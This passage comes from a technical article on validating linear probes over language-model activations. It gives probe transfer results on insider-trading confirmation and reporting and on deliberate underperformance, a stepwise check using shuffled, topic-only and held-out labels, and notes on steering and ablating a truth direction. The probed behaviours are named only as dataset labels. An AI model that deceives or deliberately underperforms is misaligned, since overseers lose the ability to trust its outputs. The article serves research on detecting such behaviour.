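| Components used by the probe | Confirming insider trading | Reporting insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
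|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 0.874 | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Best subset, chosen with labels from the new dataset | little room to improve | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 19 chosen by a language model from descriptions | about the same | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The best subsets contained only 8 to 15 components on average. Taking the same number of components in order of variance did far worse on the second and third datasets. So a probe could transfer well using directions from the role-playing data, but those data did not identify which ones. The best subsets were chosen using labels from the new dataset, so they give an upper limit rather than a practical method. The language model chose components without these labels, but its choices closed only a quarter of the gap on the hardest dataset.

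Leading components may work better if the data used to compute them are chosen well. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), probes on the leading components of activations from contrasting personas transferred better than probes on raw activations.

### A combined check

These methods fit together into a single procedure:

1. Divide the examples into groups, one for each template or topic cluster, and hold out whole groups. Compute the principal components from the training groups only.
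2. Train a probe on the first k components for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the full width. Plot training and held-out accuracy against k, together with the share of variance.
3. Repeat with the labels shuffled across all examples.
4. Repeat with topic-only labels, giving every topic one random label. Then shuffle the real labels within each topic.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with an ordinary random split, and compare.
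6. Test the original probe on a new dataset in which the suspected shortcut is absent or reversed.

The shuffled training curve illustrates Cover's result. With 160 training examples in general position, a probe with 79 components can fit half of all labellings, so high training accuracy beyond that point is weak evidence that the representation encodes the label. The shuffled held-out curve should stay near 50%. If it doesn't, the pipeline has an error, or the researcher has picked the best of many layers or features. The same kind of selection also helped the frozen SAEs at sparse probing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses shuffled labels in this way, keeps all translations of a problem in one fold, and calls the result an empirical chance reference.

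The topic-only labels reveal duplicates, but shuffling every label independently does not, because it gives two copies of the same activation unrelated labels. A probe trained on the topic-only labels can learn the label of each topic or template and score far above chance on a random split. Its accuracy should fall to about 50% when whole groups are held out, because the training data contain no information about the new groups' labels.

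Shuffling labels within topics shows how much of a probe's accuracy could come from topic alone. Suppose half of the topics have 90% positive examples and the other half have 10%. A probe that uses only the topic scores 90% with the real labels, and still scores 90% after the labels are shuffled within topics. If the probe trained on the real labels scores 92%, it does only two points better than topic alone. *CG-Probes* (2026) controls for topic in advance by pairing queries from the same topic that have different labels and assigning each topic cluster to one split.

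| Step | Failure it catches | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against k | A label that follows one leading direction | A leading direction that is a shortcut |
| Shuffled labels | Excess capacity, selection of the best layer | Duplicates, topic |
| Topic-only labels | Duplicates, memorised groups, uneven topics | Shortcuts unrelated to topic |
| Held-out groups | Wording or topics shared with the training set | A cue common to every group |
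| New dataset | Shared prompts, sources and formatting | Shortcuts present in both datasets |

No single row is sufficient. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that balancing topics did not address leakage between splits, and that matching the presentation of the two classes cut one probe's AUROC from 0.996 to 0.730. The method also works on neurons. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, a readout of whether two numbers were the same generalised to pairs of numbers that were not in its training data.

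### Decoding a property and using it

A probe that passes every step shows that a linear readout can recover the property from varied activations, but the model may never use that direction. Ying and colleagues found a direction that identified truth in all their domains, with accuracies from 85% to 100%. They then shifted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's activations along such a direction while it answered factual questions. This lowered its preference for correct answers by an average of 0.07 in log-probability, whereas directions specific to one domain raised it by 0.05. These effects are small, but the direction that decoded truth most generally was not the best one for changing behaviour.

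Removing a direction is also a weak test if other directions encode the same property. After Ying and colleagues projected out their first general direction, new probes found further directions at right angles to it that worked across domains. The old probe would fail after such an edit even though the information remained. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction therefore does not test whether a model needs the property. A researcher should keep deleting directions and training new probes until no probe succeeds. A change in the model's answers begins to show that the model was using what the probe had read only after that point, and only if the change is larger than the one from deleting the same number of random directions.
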